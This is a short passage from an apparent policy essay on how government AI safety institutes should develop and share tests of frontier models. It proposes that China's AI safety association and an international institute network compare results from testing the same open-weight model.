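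These are good reasons not to let one institute set the rules alone, but weaker reasons to keep institutes out, because few other organisations have tested unreleased frontier models and also answer to a government. Several institutes could develop a test together and publish their disagreements, and a standards body could then decide whether to refer to the test. Outside experts should be able to challenge the method before any government relies on it.

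China's closest counterpart to these institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, dates from 2025. The association and the network could try a small version of the 1988 experiment by separately testing the same open-weight model and exchanging full results. Neither side would have to reveal a secret model, and both would learn how much their measurements differ before anything depended on them.
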